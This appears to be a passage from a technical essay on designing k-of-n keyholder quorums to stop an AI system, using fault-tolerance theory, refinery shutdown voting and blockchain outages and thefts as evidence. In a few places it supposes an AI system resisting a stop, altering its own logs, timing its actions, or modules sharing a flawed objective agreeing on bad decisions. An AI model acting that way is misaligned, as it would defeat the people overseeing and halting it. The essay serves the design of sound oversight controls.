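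The covering condition shows that another kind of rule can. The signing list is {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}, and the silence list is {A, B}, {C}, {D} and {E}. Even the worst combinations, such as {A, B, C} with {D}, leave somebody out.

One suitable rule divides the keyholders into three groups, {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}, and requires signatures from at least two of them. A thief who exploits the flaw has keys from only one group. If the building loses power, any two of C, D and E can still stop the system. Stellar's software already supports rules like this. Florian and colleagues explain that Stellar operators often group the machines of one organisation so that the organisation's influence doesn't depend on how many machines it runs.

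This is the most permissive rule that fits the lists, because it accepts every group of signers that isn't contained in a set on the signing list. The strictest rule, constructed in the proof, accepts any four keyholders, or C, D and E. Every monotone rule between the two also fits the lists, such as one that accepts any three keyholders except the group A, B and C.

To compare them, suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a product flaw exposes the keys of A, B and C, and a 1% chance that their building is cut off from A and B's colleagues when a stop is needed. Each keyholder also has the usual independent 1% chance of a compromised key and 5% chance of being unreachable.

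| Rule | Chance that a thief can forge a stop | Chance that a wanted stop is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.50% | 0.26% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.010% | 3.2% |
| Two of the three groups | 0.078% | 0.26% |
| Any three except A, B and C | 0.011% | 0.47% |
| Any four, or C, D and E | 0.010% | 2.2% |

The two-group rule makes a forged stop about one-sixth as likely as 3-of-5 does, with almost the same chance of a blocked stop. Excluding only the combination of A, B and C reduces the chance of a forged stop even further, but nearly doubles the chance of a blocked one.

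The two-group rule is vulnerable to combinations of failures that the lists leave out. Stealing A's and D's keys in two unrelated thefts is enough to forge a stop, and the absence of D and E is enough to block one. If the shared product and building posed no risk, a stop would be harder both to forge and to block under 3-of-5. The lists therefore help only if they include the likely causes of failure, and they won't include a supplier that nobody knew the keyholders shared.

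The example also works only for one-way stops. The sets {A, B, C}, {D} and {E} together include every keyholder, so no rule can withstand these faults and also prevent contradictory stop and restart orders. Adding a sixth keyholder who shares no cause of failure with the others would make such a rule possible.

### Keyholders with motives

Some people would sign a false order but never refuse to sign a genuine one. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) calls such participants "alive-but-corrupt". They attack safety if they can and otherwise help the system make progress. The reasoning comes from digital money, where an attacker can profit by spending the same coins twice but usually gains nothing from a stalled system and may even lose fees.

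Suppose b of the n keyholders are fully Byzantine and p are alive but corrupt. All of them might sign a forged stop, so k must be greater than b + p. Only the Byzantine ones might refuse to sign a genuine stop, so k can be at most n − b. A 5-of-7 rule can therefore withstand two Byzantine keyholders and two alive-but-corrupt ones, but not four Byzantine ones.

Keyholders can have motives to sign a false stop order or to withhold their signature from a genuine one. A competitor who holds a key might willingly sign any order to stop the system, so they belong on the signing list. An employee of the developer is unlikely to forge an order to stop the company's own product but may refuse to sign a genuine one, so they belong on the silence list.

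### When honest people disagree

Distributed computing theory assumes that a correct participant follows a known program. Human keyholders have no such program, and honest ones may look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to stop the system, a case the liveness property doesn't cover.

A blocking set can consist of principled dissenters as well as corrupt keyholders, and a count of signatures cannot tell them apart. An organisation that wants a stop to succeed over the objections of d honest keyholders has to treat them as silent. With b corrupted keyholders and c unreachable ones, the requirement becomes

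n ≥ 2b + c + d + 1.

To allow for one of each, the organisation needs five keyholders and a threshold of two. A corrupted keyholder could then halt the system by persuading only one honest colleague.

Shared evidence causes a different problem, because one false report can lead several honest keyholders to authorize a stop by mistake. To guard against this, a designer can add everyone who relies on the same source to the signing list as a group. A false report can also wrongly reassure keyholders, especially if the AI system can alter its own logs, so the same group belongs on the silence list too.

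Under the covering condition, the keyholders need at least three separate sources. If they all rely on one source, that group alone includes everyone, and no rule works. If half rely on one source and half on another, the two groups together include everyone, and no rule works. If they are divided among three sources, a rule that requires signatures from at least two of the three groups can withstand one false source.

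The same calculation applies to employers who might order their staff to sign or to refuse, even if different employers would give different orders. Suppose every keyholder works for either the developer or a government. If the developer might order its keyholders to refuse a genuine stop, and the government might order its own to sign an unwarranted one, no rule can protect against both kinds of pressure.

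Few designers know for certain which employers would apply such pressure. Frank and colleagues suggest expressing trust as a probability of failure, lower for a long-standing contractual partner than for a member from a hostile state. They add that this probability may change with international politics.

Much of the theory still holds when the keyholders are people, because it concerns signatures and messages rather than the reasons for them. The covering condition applies whether a keyholder signs because of a bribe, a threat or an honest mistake. A latch still needs no consensus, and a machine that has lost contact still can't receive the keyholders' decision, however they reached it.

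The probabilities calculated for independent keyholders may be far too low when keyholders influence one another. Under the rule against contradictory orders, a keyholder who signs a stop, then changes their mind and signs a restart with the same number, counts as Byzantine even if they had a good reason.

### What the signatures prove

A forged stop leaves a certificate with at least k signatures. If the enforcement point keeps a copy, investigators know which keys the attacker used. This usually narrows the inquiry to a few people, but it doesn't show that any of them did wrong.

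*Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) defines a proof of guilt as a set of messages that could not exist if the accused participant had followed the protocol. A signature on an unwarranted stop doesn't meet that standard, because a keyholder might have signed it in good faith. Signatures by the same keyholder on both a stop and a restart with the same number do meet it. With seven keyholders and quorums of five, two contradictory certificates prove that at least three keys were used to break the rule against signing both.

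Two contradictory signatures identify the key that made them, but not the person who used it. The theory counts a keyholder as faulty if a thief controls the key, and signing keys do get stolen. Contradictory signatures are therefore good grounds for revoking a key, but not for punishing its owner without further evidence.

A blocked stop leaves much less evidence of misconduct, because the record has the same missing signature whether a keyholder refused to sign, was asleep, or sent a signature that the network has not delivered.

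Leases reverse which failure leaves evidence. A group that keeps a leased system running against the wishes of the other keyholders has to sign renewals, which leave a record of its members. An unwarranted halt leaves only missing signatures. *A Circuit Approach to Constructing Blockchains on Blockchains* (2024) describes a similar problem for a blockchain built on top of several others. If the combined chain loses consistency because some underlying chains stall, it may be impossible to identify who was responsible.

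### Naming the silent

The first results on identifying those who block progress were negative. In proof-of-stake blockchains, voters put down money that they can lose for misconduct. *Babylon* (2022) proves that, without additional trust assumptions, no such system can guarantee that it will identify those who caused a stall, even if messages always arrive on time. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) shows that recording evidence on Bitcoin doesn't solve the problem when attackers control half or more of the votes, unless the system uploads its blocks in full.

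Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Accountable Liveness* when a system can identify the participants who cause a stall. They made liveness testable by adding a deadline, and they assumed that over any sufficiently long stretch the network is unreliable for at most a fraction x of the time. A consensus protocol with the usual tolerances can then produce evidence against those who cause a stall exactly when x is below one half and the attackers are fewer than half of the participants.

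Their method collects accusations over many rounds of voting. In a simplified version, every round has an honest leader:

1. Whenever a round makes no progress, each participant signs a statement that blames particular others.
2. A participant receives a mark for that round if a majority blame it.
3. The protocol selects rounds in which at least a third of the participants received marks, and in which those marked overlap sufficiently with those marked in at least half of the other rounds.
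4. It convicts anyone who has marks in more than half of the selected rounds.

Honest participants are a majority, and they don't blame one another in rounds when the network works, so none of them receives a mark in those rounds. The network worked in most of the selected rounds, so no honest participant can have marks in more than half of them.

The method also always convicts at least one attacker. At least n/3 attackers receive marks in each selected round when the network worked, and the overlap requirement ensures that at least n/6 do in each of the other selected rounds. The average is therefore at least n/4 attackers per round. Since there are fewer than n/2 attackers in all, the average attacker has marks in more than half of the rounds, so at least one attacker must have marks in more than half.

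The full protocol can prove misconduct by many more attackers. With 300 participants, up to 120 attackers and a network that fails a fifth of the time, it identifies about 90 of the attackers. If the network fails two-fifths of the time, it identifies about 74.

Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues suggest that a realistic window for such a protocol would be tens of hours. If a system needs to stop within an hour, the deadline will pass long before anyone can prove who was responsible for missing it. The prospect of a penalty might deter keyholders from blocking a stop, but the evidence would come too late to enforce the stop. *SoK* (2026), a survey of designs based on the blockchain consensus protocol Tendermint, makes the same distinction. Once attackers control a third or more of the voters, the method doesn't guarantee progress, but it does make them liable for the lack of it.

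These proofs also depend on a duty to vote, which stop quorums lack. A consensus protocol specifies when every honest participant must vote, so a missing vote is a breach, but a keyholder who thinks a stop is unwarranted has every right not to sign it. To hold silent keyholders to account, an organisation would have to require a signed yes or no by a deadline. Refusals would then be signed too, and only a failure to answer would count as misconduct.

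### Silence towards only some colleagues

A participant can also answer some of the others and ignore the rest, which *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls selective silence. This can leave the ignored participants without enough votes to proceed, while everyone else sees normal behaviour.

Suppose up to two of seven keyholders may be corrupted, and keyholders B and C report receiving nothing from keyholder A. Either A ignored them, or B and C are lying to frame A. The other four see the same messages in both cases, so they can't safely accuse A. Cheng and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in any protocol in which participants can't observe one another's connections. If up to f participants may be corrupted, a corrupted participant that ignores at most f honest participants can look exactly like an honest one.

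Accusations become possible with f + 1 complaints, because at least one must come from an honest participant. But an honest complaint proves misconduct only if messages reliably arrive on time. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under ordinary partial synchrony, no protocol can identify selective silence without risking false accusations.

Vigil, their protocol, makes participants commit to a record of who has heard from whom:

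1. After each vote, every participant publishes a signed list of the votes it has received.
2. Others can challenge an entry, and the participant must then produce the signed vote.
3. Two participants count as connected only if each confirms that it heard from the other.
4. The protocol repeatedly removes anyone with too few connections, and honest participants accuse those who were removed.

A setting limits how many honest participants another participant can ignore before the protocol flags it for misconduct. Cheng and colleagues tested a version with 31 participants, 12 of them corrupted, on computers in Beijing and Shanghai. With the limit set at 15, the protocol flagged nobody when the corrupted participants ignored up to 15 honest ones, and flagged all 12 when they ignored 16.

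Implicating a participant should require accusations from a majority, even though f + 1 are enough in theory. When 2% of messages were lost, a threshold of f + 1 accusations wrongly implicated 91.2% of honest participants, compared with 0.002% for a majority threshold.

Selective silence does less harm to a plain stop than to a consensus protocol. Anyone who receives a keyholder's signature can pass it on, so the signature only needs to reach one honest collector. Keyholders can also protect themselves from false accusations by sending their signatures to several collectors or to a public record.

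### Recovering from too many faults

If more keyholders fail than a rule can withstand, its guarantees no longer apply. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden studied how a consensus protocol can recover from this under partial synchrony. They considered protocols that normally withstand corruption of fewer than a third of the participants. If a third or more are corrupted, the system may produce contradictory records, but the signatures on those records prove the guilt of at least a third of the participants.

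Recovery then takes four steps:

1. Everyone stops the protocol and sends out a signed copy of their record.
2. A leader proposes which of the provably guilty participants to remove, and how much of the record to keep.
3. The others vote on the proposal, wait to check that the leader has not sent out a rival one, and then vote again to confirm it.
4. Once more than half of the remaining participants have confirmed it, the protocol restarts without the guilty ones.

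Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that, with this procedure, the records can conflict at most once if fewer than five-ninths of the participants are corrupted, and at most twice if fewer than two-thirds are. Five-ninths is the third of participants that the protocol removes plus a third of the remaining two-thirds, which the restarted protocol can withstand.

Nine keyholders with quorums of six can normally withstand two corrupted keyholders. Suppose four are corrupted and help to sign contradictory stop and restart orders. Any two quorums of six share at least three keyholders, so the signatures prove that at least three broke the rule against signing both orders. Removing those three leaves six keyholders, of whom at most one is corrupted, and a group of six can withstand one corrupted keyholder.

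Recovery depends on a known limit on message delays during the procedure, although this limit can be much longer than normal delays. The procedure may undo anything accepted within the last two such periods, so with a limit of one hour, a restart order could be undone up to two hours after it was accepted. This wouldn't undo what the AI system did while it was running. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because under partial synchrony alone no protocol can limit how far back recovery may have to go.

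Attackers who only stay silent never trigger this procedure, because they sign nothing contradictory. Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues suggest triggering it with the evidence of stalls that their method collects, but that evidence takes much longer to gather.

If keyholders are temporarily silent, a plain stop needs no recovery procedure, because they can add their signatures when they return. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes blockchain protocols that can similarly resume after attackers temporarily hold a majority, provided that messages arrive on time and users pass on what they receive.

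If some keyholders are permanently silent, or thieves have copied some of the keys, the organisation has to change its list of keyholders and should reconsider the threshold at the same time. Revoking three keys under a 4-of-7 rule leaves four keyholders who must all sign, so one absent keyholder can block any stop until the organisation issues new keys or lowers the threshold.

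## Experience from systems that vote on stopping

Refineries and chemical plants let sensors vote on emergency shutdowns, and several blockchains have halted during an attack or a software failure. None of these systems stops an AI, but their records provide evidence of how k-of-n rules fail in practice.

### Sensors that shut down a plant

An emergency shutdown system has sensors, a small computer that compares their readings with a limit, and valves or switches that halt the process. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives an example of a system that closes two shutdown valves when at least two of its three pressure sensors read 48 bar. Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip and this rule a 2-out-of-3 vote (k = 2 and n = 3 in the notation used so far).

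A missed trip corresponds to a blocked stop, and a false (or "spurious") trip corresponds loosely to a forged stop, though false trips usually come from faulty sensors rather than theft. Ye explains that if M of N sensors can cause a trip, at least N − M + 1 must be free of false readings to prevent a false trip. The smallest blocking set is the same size, so the sum rule applies to sensors as well as keyholders.

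Engineers calculate how likely each failure is from four quantities. λ_D is the rate at which a sensor develops hidden faults that would make it miss a real danger, and λ_S is the rate at which it develops faults that raise a false alarm. T is the time between tests that reveal hidden faults, and R is the average time to repair a sensor after a false alarm. The simplified formulas below assume that sensors fail independently.

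| Vote | Chance of missing a trip | False trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | λ_D T/2 | λ_S |
| 1-out-of-2 | (λ_D T)²/3 | 2λ_S |
| 2-out-of-2 | λ_D T | 2λ_S² R |
| 2-out-of-3 | (λ_D T)² | 6λ_S² R |

If a sensor develops hidden faults at rate λ_D and is tested every T hours, a fault lasts T/2 on average before a test finds it, so the sensor's average chance of missing a trip is λ_D T/2. A 1-out-of-2 vote misses a trip only if both sensors have hidden faults. The chance of this is about (λ_D t)² at time t after a test, which averages (λ_D T)²/3 over the interval. A 2-out-of-3 vote misses a trip if any two sensors have hidden faults, and because there are three possible pairs, the chance is three times as large.

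A false trip under 2-out-of-2 voting requires both sensors to raise false alarms, the second before anyone repairs the first. Under 2-out-of-3, any of the three sensors can raise the first false alarm and either of the other two can raise the second, which gives the factor of 6. *Simplified PFD formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives the same terms for missed trips caused by independent faults.

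### What shared causes do to the ranking

Sensors of the same make, installed by the same crew, often fail together. Engineers allow for this with a factor β, the share of faults that affect all the sensors at once. When a voting scheme can tolerate one sensor failing in a given way, they multiply the formula for that failure by (1 − β)² and add a term for shared faults. This term is βλ_D T/2 for missed trips under 1-out-of-2 and 2-out-of-3 voting, and βλ_S for false trips under 2-out-of-2 and 2-out-of-3 voting.

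The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop on the international safety standard IEC 61508, has an example with pressure sensors. Each sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of 5 per 10 million hours and false-alarm faults at the same rate. Staff test the sensors once a year and repair any faults in eight hours. With β at 10%, the simplified formulas give these results.

| Vote | Missed trips, independent faults | Missed trips, 10% shared | Years between false trips, independent faults | Years between false trips, 10% shared |
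|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 0.22% | 0.22% | 228 | 228 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.0006% | 0.0224% | 114 | 114 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.44% | 0.44% | 29 million | 2,280 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.0019% | 0.0235% | 9.5 million | 2,280 |

The Association used the fuller IEC 61508 formula, which also counts faults that the sensor itself detects, and got 0.0236% for a 2-out-of-3 vote. The simplified formula gives 0.0235%, which is close enough for comparing designs.

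If faults are independent, a 1-out-of-2 vote misses a third as many real trips as a 2-out-of-3 vote. If 10% of faults have a shared cause, 1-out-of-2 misses only about 5% fewer, and it still has 20 times as many false trips. With independent faults, 2-out-of-2 has a third as many false trips as 2-out-of-3, but the shared cause removes that advantage, and 2-out-of-2 misses nearly 19 times as many real trips. A 2-out-of-3 vote is therefore close to the best on both measures, which explains much of its popularity. It also beats a single sensor on both, as the middle thresholds did in the five-keyholder table.

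Shared causes limit the benefit of adding sensors. If faults were independent, going from 1-out-of-2 to 1-out-of-3 would make missed trips about 300 times rarer. If β, the fraction of faults that come from shared causes, stays at 10%, the third sensor reduces missed trips by only about 2%. In this model, missed trips never become more than ten times rarer than with one sensor, however many the plant installs.

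Engineers disagree about how to set β. IEC 61508 guidance is to multiply it by 1.5 for a 2-out-of-3 vote, which raises the chance of a missed trip to 0.0344%. Groot instead doubles the shared term, which gives about 0.046%. With either figure, 1-out-of-2 is again clearly less likely to miss a trip, and the case for 2-out-of-3 depends on it causing fewer false trips.

Groot also disputes the tenfold limit. Two valves may both tend to stick open while another pair both tend to leak, so a third valve can still help if its weaknesses are different. Groot complains that engineers focus too much on software tools and too little on defining β. The Association similarly finds that engineers typically choose the most conservative values without a proper evaluation.

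### The valves fail more often than the vote

The sensors cause less than a fifth of the missed trips in the Association's example. The complete system fails to respond to 0.129% of real dangers. The valves account for 0.105 percentage points of that, the sensors for 0.024 and the computer for about 0.0002. The failure rate rises to 0.339% when the Association applies the larger β and assumes that annual tests find only 90% of hidden sensor faults and 85% of hidden valve faults.

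Valves correspond to enforcement points, and an AI deployment may be worse off than the plant. The plant has two valves on one pipe, and either can stop the flow. Copies of an AI workload at separate sites are more like separate pipes, so every enforcement point has to work. If each of 40 enforcement points had an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one would fail in about a third of all stops, even with a perfect quorum.

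### A theft with five of nine keys

Blockchains expose voting rules to intelligent attackers. Ronin, a blockchain used by the game Axie Infinity, had a bridge that held users' money while they moved it to and from the Ethereum network. The bridge released money when five of nine validators, the machines that vote on a blockchain's records, signed a withdrawal. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) reports that on 23 March 2022 an attacker signed two false withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* put the total at about $625 million.

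The game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four of the five keys the attacker needed. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker got all four by compromising one employee. The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation that had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions for it during heavy traffic in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team.

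This was a forgery, and it fits the counting argument exactly, since a 5-of-9 rule withstands four compromised keys and the attacker had five. A calculation that treated the keys as independent would have badly understated the risk. If each key had a separate 1% chance of compromise, the probability of an attacker holding five or more would be about one in 80 million. A list of causes that could compromise several keys at once would have shown that one intrusion could produce a quorum, if the list's author had remembered the old permission.

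Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the network or got stuck while synchronizing, so it gave up some resistance to forgery for availability. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. An attacker with the same five keys would then have needed three more, but any two silent validators could block a withdrawal, instead of five.

Ronin called its small number of validators the root cause and planned to expand from nine to 21, and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps only if separate organisations control the new keys.

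Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, so nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. A forged stop would be much easier to notice, and its victims could restart the workload, whereas the owners of stolen money have to recover it from a thief.

### A halt that validators had to arrange

In October 2022, BNB Chain needed to stop quickly because an attacker had exploited a flaw in its bridge software to forge a proof and withdraw 2 million BNB, the network's own currency. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* (2022) reports that the attacker tried to take $560 million and moved more than $100 million to other blockchains. The network was down for several hours.

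BNB Chain (2022) wrote in its apology, "Decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped." To halt the chain, its team contacted validators one by one. The chain had 44 validators in different time zones, 26 of them active, and BNB Chain says that this delayed the halt. Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance* reports that 19 of the 26 active validators took part.

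The attacker forged the withdrawal without any validator's key, so a higher signature threshold would not have prevented it. The halt succeeded but came late. The theory predicts this delay, though it doesn't predict software flaws. With the 10-minute average response time used earlier, getting responses from 19 validators one after another would take more than three hours, while asking all 26 at once would produce 19 responses in about 13 minutes.

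Halting was useful even though it came late, because most of the money was still on BNB Chain. The halt could not recover coins that had already reached other networks.

Validators halted the Cosmos Hub blockchain on 22 September after an attack on Neutron, a related network (Toon, 2026, *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*). The attack initially caused losses of $9.5 million, but the attacker extracted only about 20% of that because the rest was stuck on halted networks. Cosmos Hub was down for more than 24 hours.

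Validators halted Cosmos Hub again on 30 November because of a critical security flaw. Pingoru's *Figment* (2026) reproduces a notice from Figment, which runs one of the validators. Cosmos Labs had asked every validator to stop, and planned to publish the repaired software once validators with at least 67% of the voting power had stopped. The restart would follow eight hours later.

Cosmos Hub needs more than two-thirds of the voting power to add a block, so validators holding a third can halt it by going silent. The organisers waited until validators with 67% had stopped, which also ensured that those validators could restart the network without the others. Stopping Cosmos Hub therefore takes less voting power than restarting it. An AI stop rule with unequal quorums would work the same way, except that keyholders would stop the system by signing rather than by going silent.

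### A network that could not agree

The Stellar network halted unintentionally for 67 minutes on 15 May 2019 because its validators could not agree on new transactions. According to the Stellar Development Foundation's *Network halt*, the messaging company Keybase had taken its validator down for maintenance while others were unreliable or offline. Nobody lost money, and the records stayed consistent. The foundation says that Stellar is designed to put consistency ahead of liveness because financial institutions prefer downtime to contradictory data.

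This was a blocking failure, and researchers had warned of it a month earlier. *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (2019) simulated the loss of two validators run by the Stellar foundation. Of the network's 62 validators, 18 were already offline, so the simulation began with 20 offline. Validators that depended on those 20 could no longer reach agreement, which brought the number of failed validators to 48. The failures then spread to 60 and finally all 62.

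The real halt differed from the simulated one because the last validator to go offline was Keybase's, not one of the foundation's. *The security of the Coordicide* (2022) gives yet another explanation, that too many new validators joined within a short time and two crashed. The simulation correctly showed that a couple of failures could stop everything, but it did not predict which ones would.

Operators of key validators restored service by reducing their quorums to the most reliable members, but this left only four organisations at the core. Later, the quorums of two of these organisations no longer overlapped enough with those of the other two, and the operators had to take the network down briefly to fix this. The smaller quorums had made agreement easier but weakened the protection against contradictory records, as the overlap condition implies.

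Validators can also fail to agree even when most of them are working. On 4 December 2020, an operator on the Solana blockchain started two copies of one validator, which sent out different blocks for the same position in the record. The other validators split into three groups, none large enough to continue alone. In theory, this danger exists whenever two devices sign with the same key. A known software fault prevented the groups from exchanging the blocks they were missing. According to the Solana Foundation's *Mainnet Beta Stall*, the restart took almost six hours, mostly spent waiting for enough validators to return.

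On 14 January 2026, a bug led validators on the Sui network to calculate different results from the same transactions. Validators with more than a third of the voting power signed a different version of the results from the rest, so no version could get a quorum. The outage lasted about six hours. Sui (2026) describes such a halt as the intended response to this type of fault.

A later Sui outage shows the danger of waiting for a vote that has already failed. One routine step needed more participants than ordinary decisions did, and on 29 May too few took part because validators were restarting. The step correctly switched itself off, but a bug kept the validators from recording that it was off. After further restarts, they waited for a result that could never arrive, and the network stopped for almost six hours (Sui, 2026).

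Solana came close to another failure on 12 August 2026, when a fault at one hosting provider disconnected about 90 validators for 33 minutes. Together they had 28.83% of the voting power, according to Solana Compass' *Teraswitch Routing Failure Brought Solana Within 4.5 Points of a Finality Halt*. The network would have stopped finalizing transactions if more than 33.34% had been offline. The validators belonged to different operators, so counting operators would not have revealed the shared cause.

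### AI modules that vote on outputs

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying this kind of voting to AI itself. Instead of relying on one model, a system would run several in parallel and act only on what enough of them agreed on. It would need 3f + 1 models, or modules, to withstand f that were faulty or deceptive.

With four modules and one possible fault, a decision would work roughly as follows:

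1. Every module receives the same input and works out an answer separately.
2. The system converts the answers into comparable options, such as "brake" or "continue".
3. One module, the leader, proposes an option, and the others exchange messages about whether they accept it.
4. The system acts once three modules have agreed. If they can't agree, another module becomes leader.

A supervisor could restart any module that was repeatedly outvoted. To avoid shared mistakes, deVadoss and Artzt recommend modules with different designs, training data and suppliers. They cite the Space Shuttle as a precedent, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written software as a backup. They acknowledge that tolerating even one fault takes about four times as much computing.

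The paper reports no experiments. It doesn't measure how often AI modules fail, how often different models make the same mistake, or how often a vote would catch a dangerous action. Its examples, such as self-driving cars and drone swarms, are hypothetical.

deVadoss and Artzt leave the quorum unclear in an example with five modules and one possible fault. They would let the system act after "at least 3 (or 4)" modules have signed off. The overlap condition requires four, because two groups of three might share only the faulty module.

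Voting on outputs is different from authorizing a stop. In one of the paper's examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object in the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the car continues. That is right if the fifth module is faulty, but if it is the only one that is correct, the vote has blocked a necessary stop. Letting any one module brake would prevent this, but the car would also brake whenever a single module mistook a plastic bag for a person.

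deVadoss and Artzt recognize this tradeoff. They note that requiring three of five modules to flag a hazard reduces false alarms but may miss a danger that only one specialized module detects, and they mention 2-out-of-3 voting as a compromise. But they also describe Byzantine protocols as avoiding missed detections, because such protocols don't act without a quorum. That is cautious only if acting is the dangerous choice. When the proposed action is an emergency stop, requiring a quorum makes a missed stop more likely.

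A one-way stop would also need fewer modules. It could withstand one fault with three, whereas choosing among "brake", "continue" and "swerve" takes four because those options conflict.

A vote on outputs also leaves the modules running. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that modules with a shared flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". No module would then vote to stop, so people outside the group would still need their own way to halt it. Metere's runtime is closer to a stop mechanism because its coordinators vote on whether an agent may keep running rather than on what it should do.

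### How closely these systems resemble an AI stop

Feldgoise and colleagues cite industrial shutdown systems as an established form of kill switch. These systems and blockchains are partly similar to a mechanism for stopping an AI system.

| Setting | Failure rates | Intelligent adversary | Cost of a false halt | Is halting safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial shutdown | Estimates from equipment data and regular tests | Absent from the usual calculations | Lost production and a risky restart | Yes, by design |
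| Blockchain | Good records of outages, little data on key theft | Yes, sometimes a state | Hours without transactions | Usually, because the records survive |
| AI modules voting on outputs | Not measured | Possibly one of the modules | Depends on the task | Not always, as with a moving car |
| Order to stop an AI system | Mostly unknown | Yes, possibly the AI system | From a nuisance to loss of life | Depends on who relies on it |

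Industrial engineers can estimate a missed-trip rate of 0.02% because they have failure data for each type of sensor and can test the equipment on a schedule. Few organisations could do this for an AI stop. If an organisation ran a full drill every week for a year without a failure, and the drills were independent and realistic, it could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure was below 5.6%. That would qualify for the lowest of the four reliability levels in IEC 61508, which allows a failure rate of 1% to 10%. Showing that the chance was below 1% would take 299 successful drills, or almost six years of them.

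The drills would also provide little evidence of how well the quorum resists an adversary. Industrial formulas treat shared faults as accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker looks for whatever the keys have in common. If β were 50% instead of 10%, a 2-out-of-3 vote would miss 0.11% of trips, only half as many as a single sensor. At Ronin, one intrusion reached every key the attacker needed, so the nine keys offered little more protection than one. Unlike a faulty pressure sensor, an AI system trying to keep running could also choose when to act.

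False halts do harm beyond the lost service. Ye warns that frequent false trips lead operators to distrust a shutdown system and bypass it, sometimes permanently, and that every unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. Operators of an AI system could likewise disconnect a stop mechanism that often halts a useful service without good reason, and the next genuine stop would then fail. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, requires designers to state a maximum false-trip rate, although Ye notes that neither standard gives a formula for calculating it.

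Plant operators can rely on automatic trips because they know in advance what a safe shutdown looks like, and a pressure of 48 bar is an unambiguous signal to begin one. AI incidents seldom produce such a clear signal. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, before ordering a stop, officials must identify where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, and how they will verify that the intervention worked.

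Halting a blockchain also freezes any stolen coins that the thief has not yet moved elsewhere, because the coins exist only as entries in a shared record. AI operators lack this advantage. Blockchains also stop by default when too few validators respond. If stopping an AI system required a stop certificate, the failure that interrupted Stellar's service for 67 minutes would have let an unwanted AI workload run for another 67 minutes.
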